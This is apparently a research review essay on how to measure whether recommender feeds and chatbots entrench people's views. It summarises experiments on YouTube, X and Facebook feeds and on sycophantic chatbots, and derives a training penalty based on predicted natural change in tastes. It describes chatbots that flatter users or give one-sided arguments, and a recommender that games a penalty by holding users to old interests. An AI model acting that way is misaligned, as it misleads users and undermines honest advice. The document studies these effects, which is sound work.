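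Three experiments used this design, and a fourth showed people fixed sequences of videos that either became more extreme or did not. In total, 8,883 people took part. Those in the first three experiments answered questions about their opinions a week before watching and again right after. They watched for 23 minutes on average.

Compared with balanced recommendations, slanted ones raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. But the effects on opinions were mostly too small to distinguish from zero, although the experiments could reliably detect differences of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two exceptions were both in a minimum-wage experiment with participants from the polling firm YouGov. Slanted recommendations left conservatives 0.03 further to the right than balanced ones did, and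 left moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 further to the right. The sequences that became more extreme had no additional effect.

The control group in these experiments saw balanced videos, so the baseline is close to unbiased information. Slanted recommendations could entrench someone's view only if balanced ones would have changed it, and 23 minutes is a short time to change the mind of a committed liberal or conservative. The experiments are therefore a better test of whether a slanted feed quickly radicalizes people than of whether it keeps them from reconsidering over a year. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects of longer exposure or effects on a small, susceptible group.

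### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose between a feed ranked by the platform's algorithm and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments run at once on these feeds. The researchers paid 4,965 active US users to spend about seven weeks that summer on a randomly assigned feed. About three-quarters had previously used the algorithmic feed, and the rest the chronological one. Some participants therefore switched the algorithm on, some switched it off, and the others kept their existing feed and served as control groups.

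People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one ended up 0.12 standard deviations more conservative, on an index of policy priorities and current events, than those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Their party loyalties and feelings about the two parties did not change measurably.

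Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. People who left it differed from those who stayed on it by 0.02 standard deviations on the same index, which is indistinguishable from zero. About 3,760 people took part in the switch-off experiment and only about 1,200 in the switch-on experiment, so a small sample doesn't explain the difference in results.

The researchers found a likely reason in the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed posts by political activists 27% more often than the chronological feed and posts by news organizations 58% less often. Of the participants who switched the algorithm on and shared their account names, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The researchers then worked out what both groups' chronological feeds would have contained, and found that posts by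 conservative accounts were 60% more common in those of people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm. Switching back would not have removed these posts, because people kept following the accounts they had found through the algorithm.

People had chosen their original feeds, so the two experiments involved different kinds of users. Those who had picked the chronological feed were slightly older and more often had a college degree. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, but they can't rule out a difference in personality. Someone who bothers to turn an algorithm off may also respond to it differently.

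This experiment is evidence that the algorithm influenced people, but it is less clear whether it entrenched their views. The researchers asked about policy, Trump and Ukraine only in the final survey. The algorithm may have made people more conservative, or people on the chronological feed may have become less conservative over the summer while the algorithm kept the others from doing the same. Both explanations would produce the same estimate of influence. Asking the questions at the start as well would have helped to tell them apart.

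The algorithm also did not simply narrow what people saw. Conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political posts Democrats saw with the algorithm and 5.4% without it, and Democrats' opinions hardly changed. Republicans and independents, who accounted for most of the effect on opinions, saw only a slightly larger share of conservative posts with the algorithm (54.2% instead of 52.4%), but it also showed them more activists from their own side.

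### Leaving a feed and never having used it

People who leave a system are different from people who never used it. They keep the accounts they followed, the opinions they formed and perhaps the habit of ignoring certain newspapers. A trial that takes users off a system measures how much of its effect wears off during the trial. If the total effect is $E$, and people lose a fraction $k$ of what remains each week, a trial of $t$ weeks will find

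$$E\left[1-(1-k)^t\right]$$

Suppose that after two years on a feed, users' belief in some claim is 0.30 higher than if they had never joined. If they close a fifth of the gap each week after leaving, as Tom did when left alone, a seven-week trial will measure an effect of 0.24. If they still follow the same accounts and close only a hundredth of the gap each week, it will measure 0.02. The feed had the same effect in both cases, but a researcher who found 0.02 might well conclude that it was harmless.

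A removal trial resembles the stepwise inaction baseline, but the inaction baseline requires people who never used the system. Removal trials are still the right way to find out what would happen if a platform changed its feed tomorrow, because its users would already have used the old feed.

This may be one reason experiments on Facebook have found so little. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure the effects of earlier years on the platform, and that reducing like-minded content might not reverse the effects of increasing it. They found no sign that their results varied with how long people had been on Facebook. That finding is hard to interpret, because long-time users have more to recover from but may also recover more slowly. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that accounts people already followed could also explain why an earlier experiment, which gave Facebook and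 Instagram users a chronological feed, had no detectable effect on their political attitudes.

Changing or removing a feed sometimes has a measurable effect. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports an experiment in which a language model reordered the feeds of 1,256 people on X for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. Moving posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party up or down the feed shifted people's feelings about that party by two points on a 100-point scale. The reordering could push down hostile posts from accounts that people already followed, which switching to a chronological feed does not do. Gauthier and colleagues make a similar point about a 2018 experiment in which people left Facebook and became less polarized.

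An auditor can best measure a feed's full effect by assigning people at random when they sign up. Nyhan and colleagues also recommend experiments with new users. A platform could give some new users a plain feed for their first year and compare them with those who had the normal feed from the start. This would still miss part of the effect, because the algorithm would have influenced the opinions of some of the plain-feed users' friends. Of these studies, the switch-on half of the X experiment comes closest to this design, but its participants were already on the platform and some may have tried the algorithm before.

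### Forgetting time

Because people change slowly, researchers can test the recommender with programs instead. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used programs that logged in to YouTube and watched videos in the same order as real people had. The viewing histories came from desktop browsing that the research company Nielsen had recorded for a panel of 87,988 Americans.

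In one experiment, four bots watched the same 60 videos from a real user's history, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the videos that the user had watched next. The other three followed simple rules, such as always taking the top recommendation in the sidebar. On average, the rule-following bots watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the bot that copied the user. The difference was largest for users who watched a lot of far-right content. These users' own choices seem to have narrowed their viewing more than the recommendations did.

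A separate experiment tested whether YouTube holds users to their former tastes. The researchers chose 44 histories with a lot of far-right content. Bots watched 30 or 120 videos from one of these histories and then switched to the history of someone who watched mostly moderate channels. Throughout, the researchers recorded what YouTube recommended. The number of videos that it takes for the recommendations to catch up with the new taste is the recommender's forgetting time. An auditor could define it as the smallest $T$ such that

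$$\left| r^{\text{switched}}_t - r^{\text{moderate}}_t \right| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } t \ge T$$

where $r_t$ is the average partisanship of the videos recommended after $t$ further videos, "switched" refers to the bot that changed its viewing, "moderate" refers to a user who watched moderate videos all along, and $\varepsilon$ is a difference small enough to ignore.

In the sidebar next to each video, the forgetting time was about 30 videos, whether the bot had previously watched 30 or 120 far-right videos. The homepage adjusted more slowly. Although its average partisanship also became roughly neutral after about 30 videos, a small share of far-right videos remained after 90, and the old recommendations lasted longer when the bot had a longer history. As with beliefs, the average does not show all of the persistence, so an auditor should also count the recommendations that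 still reflect the old taste.

Measuring forgetting time directly tests one way a system could entrench tastes. If someone loses interest in far-right videos and the recommender keeps offering them for months, the person's feed still reflects a taste they no longer have. The test needs no survey or estimate of how often people change, because the researchers make the change themselves. A company could run it before every update. It would also expose a recommender that had learned to avoid a static penalty by pulling users back to their original interests, since its forgetting time would be very long.

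But the test measures the recommender, not the people who use it. The bots went straight to the moderate videos, whatever YouTube recommended. A person who is only starting to lose interest may keep clicking on the old recommendations while they last, which gives the system no sign that their interest has faded. Watching thirty videos takes ten days at three a day, but more than half a year at one a week. Hosseinmardi and colleagues compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, and they cannot rule out that YouTube would have responded differently at normal speed. Their results also apply only to YouTube after 2019, when it changed its algorithm to recommend less borderline content.

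The bots' new taste also came from outside the recommender. In Knight's thought experiment about 1978, a service could have a short forgetting time for disco fans who discovered hip-hop at a party, yet never play hip-hop to the other fans. Detecting that kind of narrowing requires comparing how many new interests people develop with and without the recommender, using one of the measures of variety.

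### Designing a trial for entrenchment

The evidence is fairly reassuring about the short-term political effects of narrowed exposure. Neither three months with fewer like-minded posts nor 23 minutes with more like-minded videos changed average attitudes much, and when bots left a partisan niche, YouTube's sidebar recommendations soon changed to match. But the experiments with people kept them under the assigned conditions for about three months at most, and lasting changes were rare in Vaisey and Kiley's data even over two to four years. The main outcomes were also mostly averages of political attitudes, which don't show whether a feed kept people's tastes in music or news from broadening or made them less open to evidence.

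A trial designed to detect entrenchment would assign people to groups when they join, last at least a year and focus on subjects on which opinions are already changing. Instead of comparing only averages, it would count the people who adopted a new view and still held it at a later survey, and it would end with an evidence probe. It would not need a larger sample than researchers have already recruited. Nyhan and colleagues had about 11,700 people per group, five times as many as they would need to detect a feed that halved a natural change of 2%, if a repeated survey removed most of the temporary changes.

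## Testing chatbots that agree with their users

The results of experiments on chatbots that agree with their users depend on the control group as much as the results of experiments on feeds do. Researchers have compared these chatbots with no chatbot, with chatbots that talked about something else, with neutral chatbots and with chatbots that argued back. An agreeable chatbot can look harmless when compared with no chatbot but harmful when compared with one that argues back.

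### Compared with no chatbot

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann, makes the broadest comparison between decisions made with a chatbot and without one. In March 2026, they gave 1,510 US adults ten decisions each from a set of 30. In one, people chose how much of $3 to send to a stranger, when the money would double on the way but might get lost. In others, they divided money between a savings account and an investment fund, forecast a company's earnings, or rated a policy that would raise both incomes and prices.

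Participants first read about the decision and said which way they were leaning, for instance toward sending a little or a lot. They were then randomly assigned to make their final choice straight away, to talk to an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes first, or to talk first to a chatbot instructed to make them feel confident about their leaning. Each participant made three or four decisions under each condition.

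The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It knew which way people were leaning, because the suggested opening message included this, and it gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. If this drove people further in the direction they already favored, the choices of people with opposite leanings should have moved apart. The change in the gap between them is

$$\Delta = \left(\bar y^{\,\text{chat}}_{\text{up}} - \bar y^{\,\text{none}}_{\text{up}}\right) - \left(\bar y^{\,\text{chat}}_{\text{down}} - \bar y^{\,\text{none}}_{\text{down}}\right)$$

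where $\bar y$ is the average final choice, "up" and "down" are the two leanings (such as sending a lot or a little), and "chat" and "none" refer to people who did and did not talk to the chatbot. The results, in standard deviations, were as follows.

| | Shift in choices of people leaning up | Shift in choices of people leaning down | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | – | – | 1.03 |
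| Ordinary chatbot | −0.11 | +0.10 | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | −0.01 | +0.02 | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap. The more sycophantic one had no detectable effect. The ordinary chatbot's estimated effect was toward agreement in 25 of the 30 decisions. Only one decision, how much to pay for two bags of coffee, showed even borderline evidence that it drove people apart.

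Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82% wrongly predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would drive people apart. Only six predicted that the chatbot would bring people together but that its sycophancy would work against this.

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that even sycophantic advice contains information. Someone who leans toward sending a lot of money has probably already thought of reasons to do so. Two more arguments for it may add little, while a single argument against it may be new to her. People may also discount the flattery, or listen more readily to someone who has just agreed with them. In line with this explanation, the ordinary chatbot made people's answers 0.12 standard deviations more accurate in tasks with a correct answer.

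The results also count against the possibility, which the researchers considered, that sycophancy backfired by making people suspicious. If it had, the more sycophantic chatbot should have brought people closer together than the ordinary one, but it did the reverse. Extra thinking time is also an unlikely explanation, since the effect depended on what the chatbot wrote and was no larger in tasks that people spent longer on.

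Across tasks and chatbots, the gap was about 0.011 standard deviations wider for each extra percentage point of arguments that supported the user's leaning. Such arguments made up 62% of the total for the ordinary chatbot and 77% for the more sycophantic one. If the trend is a straight line, a chatbot that gave equal numbers of arguments on both sides would narrow the gap by about a third of a standard deviation, and a chatbot would start to widen the gap when about 80% of its arguments supported the user's leaning. These are rough extrapolations, but they suggest that an auditor could learn a lot from counting arguments.

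The experiment is good evidence that an ordinary chatbot doesn't push people further in the direction they are leaning when they face a new decision. It is weaker evidence about entrenchment, because people in the no-chatbot group went straight from their leaning to their choice, with nothing like Tom's sister or his newspaper to change their minds. This means there was almost no natural change for the chatbot to prevent.

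Users of the more sycophantic chatbot moved only 0.03 standard deviations closer together, compared with 0.22 for users of the ordinary one, so the added sycophancy removed about 85% of the movement. This left people almost where they would have been if they had talked to no one, so a penalty measured against inaction would be close to zero. A penalty measured against the ordinary chatbot's advice would count most of the lost movement.

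### Compared with a less agreeable chatbot

In their *Science* article, Cheng and colleagues compared approving replies with disapproving ones in three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. The first two used dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose cases in which the forum had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Participants imagined being the poster and read a reply that either approved of the poster's actions or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives.

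| Experiment | Participants | How much more "in the right" people felt after approval | How much less willing they were to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, replies varied in warmth | 804 | 2.07 | 1.34 |
| Imagined dilemma, replies varied in their stated source | 801 | 1.55 | 1.04 |
| Real conflict | 800 | 1.03 | 0.49 |

The differences are in points on a seven-point scale. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received disapproval, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. These messages are closer to real behavior than a rating is, although the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory.

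Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, so all these differences could come from approval, disapproval or both. They found that people often interpreted neutral replies as approval.

In the imagined dilemmas, the disapproving reply matched what human readers had concluded, so the difference between the groups is an estimate of how far the approving reply left people from where a human adviser would have led them. The experiment on real conflicts allows no such estimate, because nobody else had judged those quarrels. Some participants were presumably in the right, and for them the disapproving assistant may have been the misleading one.

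*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group's chatbot had instructions to affirm their views on gun control, another's had instructions to question them, and a third's had none. The control group talked to a chatbot about owning cats and dogs. Before and after the conversation, everyone rated their support for gun control and how certain they were.

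*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the affirming chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. The chatbot without instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, which the researchers had not expected.

The conversation about pets is a good control because it takes the same few minutes but doesn't touch on the subject. It serves roughly the same purpose as Assistant B did for Tom. The before-and-after ratings also show whether a difference arose because one group became more extreme or the other became less so, which Cheng and colleagues' comparison can't do. The experiment detected a push toward the extremes, but it could hardly show whether the affirming chatbot prevents change, because few people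 change their minds about gun control during a conversation about pets, so the control group again had almost no natural change to prevent.

In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated two parts of sycophancy, validation and one-sided facts. The affirming chatbot led to more extreme attitudes than the disagreeable one when both provided facts, but their effects on extremity did not differ when neither provided facts. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

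Other experiments suggest that content matters more than tone. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the share of supporting arguments predicted a chatbot's effect on choices better than how much it agreed with or flattered the user. Cheng and colleagues found that neither a warm, humanlike style nor being told that a person had written the reply changed how people judged their own conduct. But the approving replies in their study were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A company that removed the compliments but kept the one-sided arguments might make its chatbot less irritating without much changing its influence on beliefs.

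### Compared with balanced and opposing chatbots

Song and colleagues counted the people who changed their minds, which looks like a good way to detect entrenchment, but their groups were small. Nine of the 29 people with the balanced chatbot changed their stated opinion (31%), as did 16 of the 27 with the opposing one (59%) and nine of the 27 with the reinforcing one (33%).

The difference of 2 percentage points between the reinforcing and balanced chatbots has a 95% confidence interval from about −22 to +27 points. The reinforcing chatbot could therefore have prevented most of the changes seen with the balanced one, or nearly doubled them. A trial would need about 115 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a chatbot that halved the 31% rate.

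Only the difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant, and it would not have stayed significant after a standard correction for three comparisons. The paper's summary of results also lists the difference between the opposing and reinforcing chatbots as significant, but it was not significant in the test reported in the main text. All participants discussed the same subject, and the chatbots were built on GPT-3.5, which was already an old model.

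Even a much larger version of the study would not show how many people would have changed their answers without a chatbot. Moving from "agree" to "not sure" counted as a change, and some people will do that just because someone asks them twice. This may be why a third of the reinforcing chatbot's users changed their opinion after several minutes of hearing that they were right.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, report a similar but larger experiment. They had 200 people discuss three policy proposals, including a four-day workweek, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement, two others were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the default version had no special instructions.

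People changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, and the rate did not differ significantly between versions. But this figure includes people who became more extreme as well as those who became more moderate or switched sides. Excluding those who became more extreme changes the results.

| Version | Opinion changed | Opinion became stronger | Other changes | Confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
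| Objective | 36.1% | 19.0% | 17.1% | 13.9% |
| Default | 37.7% | 28.3% | 9.4% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 35.7% | 28.0% | 7.7% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 38.9% | 26.4% | 12.5% | 9.7% |

Nearly half of the changes with the objective version were toward moderation or the other side, compared with only a quarter with the default version. The total number of changes was about the same because fewer people hardened their views with the objective version. An auditor who looked only at how often views changed would conclude that the two versions had the same effect.

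The figures come from only about 50 people per version, so chance could account for differences of this size. Opinions also softened more often with the strongly sycophantic version than with the default one, which is not what a simple theory of entrenchment would predict. The clearest result is that the odds of confidence falling were about five times as high with the objective version as with the default, although the test for any difference among all four versions just missed significance after correction.

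Naveed and Fain had no group without a chatbot either. Their default version often agreed with users even without instructions to. On one set of test questions, its answer matched the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, when 50% would have been neutral. Comparing it with the sycophantic versions therefore compares degrees of agreeableness, and a small difference doesn't mean that agreeableness has a small effect.

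### Three weeks of agreeable advice

An assistant could also entrench people's views indirectly, by making them less inclined to talk to anyone who might disagree. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues studied this in five experiments with 3,075 people in total, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*.

In one study, 592 people described a personal problem and named a friend, partner or relative they would normally take it to. They then discussed the problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral assistant. Those with the sycophantic assistant expected to need more effort to make this person understand them, by 0.18 standard deviations. They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough, by 0.26 standard deviations.

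In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant, for three weeks. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which uncritical support could do harm.

At the end, people with the sycophantic assistant rated their satisfaction with their social lives 0.19 points lower on a seven-point scale than those with the neutral one. They felt almost as well understood by the assistant as by the people around them; the gap was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. This seemed to account for much of the difference in satisfaction. But they spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did.

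So the experiment found that people felt differently about human contact, but not that they had less of it. This is at most an early sign of narrowing. Time spent with people is a rough measure of contact, because someone can spend her usual Friday evening with friends and never mention a quarrel she has already discussed with her assistant. The feeling of having talked enough makes this plausible, but Ibrahim and colleagues did not show that it happened.

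It's unclear whether the sycophantic assistant made people less satisfied than they would have been without AI, because the researchers measured social satisfaction in the weekly surveys and the no-assistant group answered only the first and last surveys. Instead, the neutral assistant might have made people more satisfied while the sycophantic one had no effect.

The researchers also measured intellectual humility, a person's readiness to accept that they might be wrong. The sycophantic and neutral groups differed by 0.01 standard deviations. With groups of this size, the result rules out a large effect but not one of 0.1 standard deviations. The measure is also a general self-assessment, and someone may consider herself open-minded while being quite sure that she is right in a particular dispute with her brother.

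### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from their choice of comparison group. After each conversation in the three-week experiment, people with the sycophantic assistant were more certain of their views than those with the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than those with the neutral one. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a follow-up with 1,099 people on conflicts with others. Compared with a neutral assistant, one conversation with a sycophantic assistant did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This makes it more likely that disapproval caused much of the effects that Cheng and colleagues found, although the two experiments used different questions.

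To make their assistant neutral, Ibrahim and colleagues had a second model delete any remaining validation from its replies. If people still read the result as mild approval, as Cheng and colleagues' participants often did, the two assistants differed less than the researchers intended, and the comparison would understate the effect of approval.

The subject of the conversation probably matters too. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbots could offer considerations that people had just overlooked. A chatbot that hears about a quarrel knows only one side of it. In Batista and Griffiths's number game, an example that fit a player's guess taught the player almost nothing. The Americans who discussed gun control had mostly heard the main arguments before. In these last three cases, people get less new information to offset the agreement than they would in an unfamiliar decision about savings or forecasts.

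Certainty is a poor way to compare the studies, because it rises after both helpful and unhelpful conversations. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale across all versions. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot also made people surer of their answers. However, their study also measured how sure people were that the right choice lay on the side they had first favored. People with opposite leanings did not move apart on this measure, so they had become surer of their final answer but not of their original side. The other experiments would be easier to interpret if they had included both measures.

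Nobody has tested whether the effects of agreement about one belief accumulate over months. The conversations in most of these studies lasted a few minutes. In a three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people's certainty stayed flat or fell slightly from one conversation to the next. But participants picked from a list of 16 topics, and the assistant remembered nothing of earlier conversations. The result may not apply to someone who complains about the same colleague every evening to an assistant that remembers the whole story.

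Whether people prefer a sycophantic chatbot depends on what they compare it with. Rathje and colleagues' participants preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic assistant. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and Naveed and Fain's rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the default. One explanation that fits all four results is that people dislike it when a chatbot challenges them or withholds support, but current chatbots already agree with them about as much as they want. If so, a company that trains on user ratings would have little reason to make its chatbot more agreeable, but would lose approval by making it less agreeable.

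### Designs that could detect prevented change

Suppose researchers test a chatbot on a group of people who share Tom's belief about the bypass and give it an average probability of 0.70. The chatbot keeps everyone at exactly 0.70. The study's result depends on its design, and the numbers used here for the other groups are invented.

| Design | Comparison group ends at | Agreeable chatbot's users end at | Apparent influence |
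|---|---|---|---|
| One session, no chatbot | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| One session, balanced chatbot | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| One session, opposing chatbot | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Ten weeks, no chatbot | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.27 |

The first design cannot detect this chatbot's influence, because nothing else happens to the comparison group during the session. Both Conlon and Schwardmann's no-chatbot group and Rathje and colleagues' control group are groups of this kind. Comparing chatbot users with them can show that a chatbot pushes people further than they would have gone, but a null result is evidence only against that kind of influence.

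The second and third designs show that two chatbots differ. They are evidence of prevented change only if people would otherwise have talked to the other chatbot or someone like it. That assumption is reasonable for a company choosing between two versions of its product, since people will use one or the other, but it is a poor one for someone studying how chatbots have affected public opinion, because few people would otherwise talk to someone who disputes everything they believe.

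The fourth design relies on evidence that people encounter in their ordinary lives, and the control group shows how people respond to that evidence without an assistant. Of these studies, only Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment has most of what this design requires. It would also have needed a question about a particular belief or quarrel that was unresolved at the start, put to everyone, including the group without an assistant, at the start and again at the end.

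A shorter experiment can work if it includes an evidence probe. Conlon and Schwardmann's design would need only one more step, giving everyone the same new information between the conversation and the final choice.

Song and colleagues had a research assistant disagree with every participant, and these discussions could have supplied the evidence for such a probe. The researchers would have needed a group that hadn't talked to a chatbot before the discussion. They would also have needed private ratings from before and after the discussion, because the research assistant's script ended each one in agreement.

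## Building a penalty from predicted natural change

A trial can measure a system's influence only after people have used it, and a company can't run one for every version it tries during training. To train a recommender that doesn't entrench tastes, the company has to predict how users would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues do this by training a model of users on past records. They use it to simulate the same people under the new recommender and under natural conditions, then penalize the recommender for the difference.

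### Predicting how tastes develop

For each user, the records list the slates (the sets of items that the recommender offered) and the item that the user chose from each one. They don't show the user's tastes, so the model has to infer them. Carroll and colleagues describe a taste at time $t$ as a list of numbers $u_t$, and the chosen item as a list $x_t$ of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the user's engagement with the item:

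$$\hat r_t(u_t) = u_t^\top x_t$$

If the two entries stand for football and cooking, a viewer with the taste (1,0) gets 1 from a football video, (1,0), and 0 from a cooking video, (0,1).

The method has four steps.

1. The designer assumes a rule for how people choose. In the experiments, a user picks item $x$ with a probability proportional to $P(x)\,e^{\beta u_t^\top x}$, where $P(x)$ is the item's share of the slate and $\beta$ says how reliably she picks what she likes.
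2. A neural network learns from the records. It estimates a user's current taste from her slates and choices so far, and the choice rule turns this estimate into a prediction of her next choice. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the choices that people really made.
3. The designer simulates the user under the new recommender. The network estimates her taste, the recommender offers a slate, and the program draws a choice from the predicted probabilities. It adds the slate and the choice to her history and repeats the process. The average of many such futures is the predicted development of her taste.
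4. The designer runs the simulation again with a recommender that offers random content, which stands in for natural change.

Simulations that start from users' present tastes leave out any changes the old recommender has already caused. Carroll and colleagues therefore add a network that estimates a user's taste at her first visit from her later choices, and another that simulates how this taste would have developed from there. This gives an inaction baseline, whereas starting from the present would be like a trial that takes current users off a feed. The predictions for these alternative pasts were somewhat less accurate than the other predictions.

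A wrong choice rule leads to wrong estimates of taste. When the researchers gave the network a moderately wrong rule, its estimates were still close to the best possible ones, but they got worse as the rule became less accurate. A wrong rule also made the network worse at predicting choices, which is a useful warning sign because a company can observe choices but not tastes.

For entrenchment, the training records may matter more than the rule. In the simulation, half the records came from a recommender that offered a random selection 80% of the time, so the network could learn from plenty of nearly natural change. But if a music service has always kept its disco fans on disco, its records will include hardly anyone who acquired a new taste. A network trained on them might well predict that these fans would never have acquired one. The predicted natural baseline would then be close to the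 static one, and the penalty would miss the same influence. The service could reduce this risk by giving a small group of users random content and adding their records to the training data.

### The distance between two developments

The penalty needs a number for how far the predicted development under the new recommender, $u^\pi$, is from the natural one, $u^{\text{nat}}$. Carroll and colleagues take each item that the user chooses under the new recommender and score it twice, once by the taste she has at that point and once by the taste she would naturally have had. They subtract the second score from the first and add up the differences over all $T$ steps:

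$$D(u^\pi, u^{\text{nat}}) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \mathbb{E}\left[(x_t^\pi)^\top u_t^\pi - (x_t^\pi)^\top u_t^{\text{nat}}\right]$$

The result is large when the content suits her actual taste but not the taste she would have developed naturally. Unlike an ordinary distance, it can be negative, which happens when the content suits her natural taste better than her actual one. A recommender can therefore lower its penalty by offering things she would have grown to like.

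They also compute the distance from her initial taste $u_0$, and the training objective subtracts both distances from engagement, with weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$:

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\hat r_t(u_t^\pi)\right] - \nu_1 D(u^\pi, u_0) - \nu_2 D(u^\pi, u^{\text{nat}})$$

Each distance contains the engagement term, so we can collect the terms. Up to a constant factor, what remains is a sum of three scores for the same items:

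$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[(x_t^\pi)^\top u_t^\pi + \nu_1' (x_t^\pi)^\top u_0 + \nu_2' (x_t^\pi)^\top u_t^{\text{nat}}\right]$$

The recommender earns three scores, for how well its content suits the user as she is now, as she was at the start and as she would naturally have become. Carroll and colleagues weighted the scores equally, which corresponds to setting $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ to one third. They describe the combination as a hedge, because each score alone is a flawed measure of what is good for the user.

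### What the simulation found

The researchers tested the method on simulated users, whose real tastes they could look up. Each taste and each item was a point on a circle. Users started near 130 degrees and adapted to the feed. The researchers made users choose more predictably around 80 degrees, and even more so around 270, so that a recommender could engage them more easily there. With random content, most users drifted toward 80 degrees, but a recommender trained to maximize long-term engagement drove them to 270.

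The records were 10,000 simulated histories of 10 steps each. For the main comparison, the researchers trained and scored the recommenders with the true simulated users instead of the network that had learned from these records. They wanted to find out how well the penalty works when nothing has to be estimated.

| Total score of the chosen items | Short-term recommender, no penalty | Long-term recommender, no penalty | Long-term recommender with penalty |
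|---|---|---|---|
| By current tastes (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By natural tastes | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| By initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Distance from natural tastes | 3.70 | 8.58 | 0.71 |
| Distance from initial tastes | 3.72 | 7.57 | −0.93 |

The last two rows follow from the first three by subtraction. The penalty reduced the long-term recommender's distance from natural tastes by more than 90%. It also reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that reduction slight, though few companies would agree. Engagement was about 8% lower than with a recommender that maximizes only engagement with the next item.

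The learned network worked well for training. A recommender trained entirely on its simulated users scored 5.48 for engagement and 4.43 by natural tastes when the researchers tested it on the true ones. The network was less reliable for measurement. Its estimate of the distance from natural tastes was 3.53 instead of 8.58 for the unpenalized long-term recommender, and 1.54 instead of 0.71 for the penalized one. The estimates ranked the two correctly but reduced a twelvefold difference to about a twofold one. An auditor could use such a network to decide which of two recommenders stays closer to natural tastes, but not whether either stays below a fixed limit.

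These results are evidence that the penalty can stop a recommender from pushing users somewhere new, but they are only weak evidence about entrenchment. Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a world in which moving users increased the recommender's reward, so penalizing distance from initial tastes and penalizing distance from natural tastes both discouraged the same behavior. A test of entrenchment would start users at 270 degrees, where they are most predictable, and let their natural drift take them elsewhere. The unpenalized recommender would then get more reward by keeping them where they were, which a penalty on distance from natural tastes would discourage and a penalty on distance from initial tastes would encourage.

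The penalized recommender may also have favored old tastes. Its content suited users' initial tastes (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28) or their natural ones (4.57). This may be partly because initial tastes were tightly clustered, while natural ones were more spread out and so harder to suit. But a recommender that kept serving users' initial tastes after they had changed would produce the same pattern.

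### Testing the distance on two topics

We can check by hand what the simulation left out. Suppose a viewer likes football, so her taste is (1,0). Left alone, she would lose interest in it and come to like cooking, so her natural taste would be (0,1). The service keeps showing her football, and her taste stays at (1,0). A football video now scores 1 by her current taste, 1 by her initial taste and 0 by her natural taste. The distance from the start is 1 − 1 = 0 and the distance from natural change is 1 − 0 = 1, so only the second detects the entrenchment.

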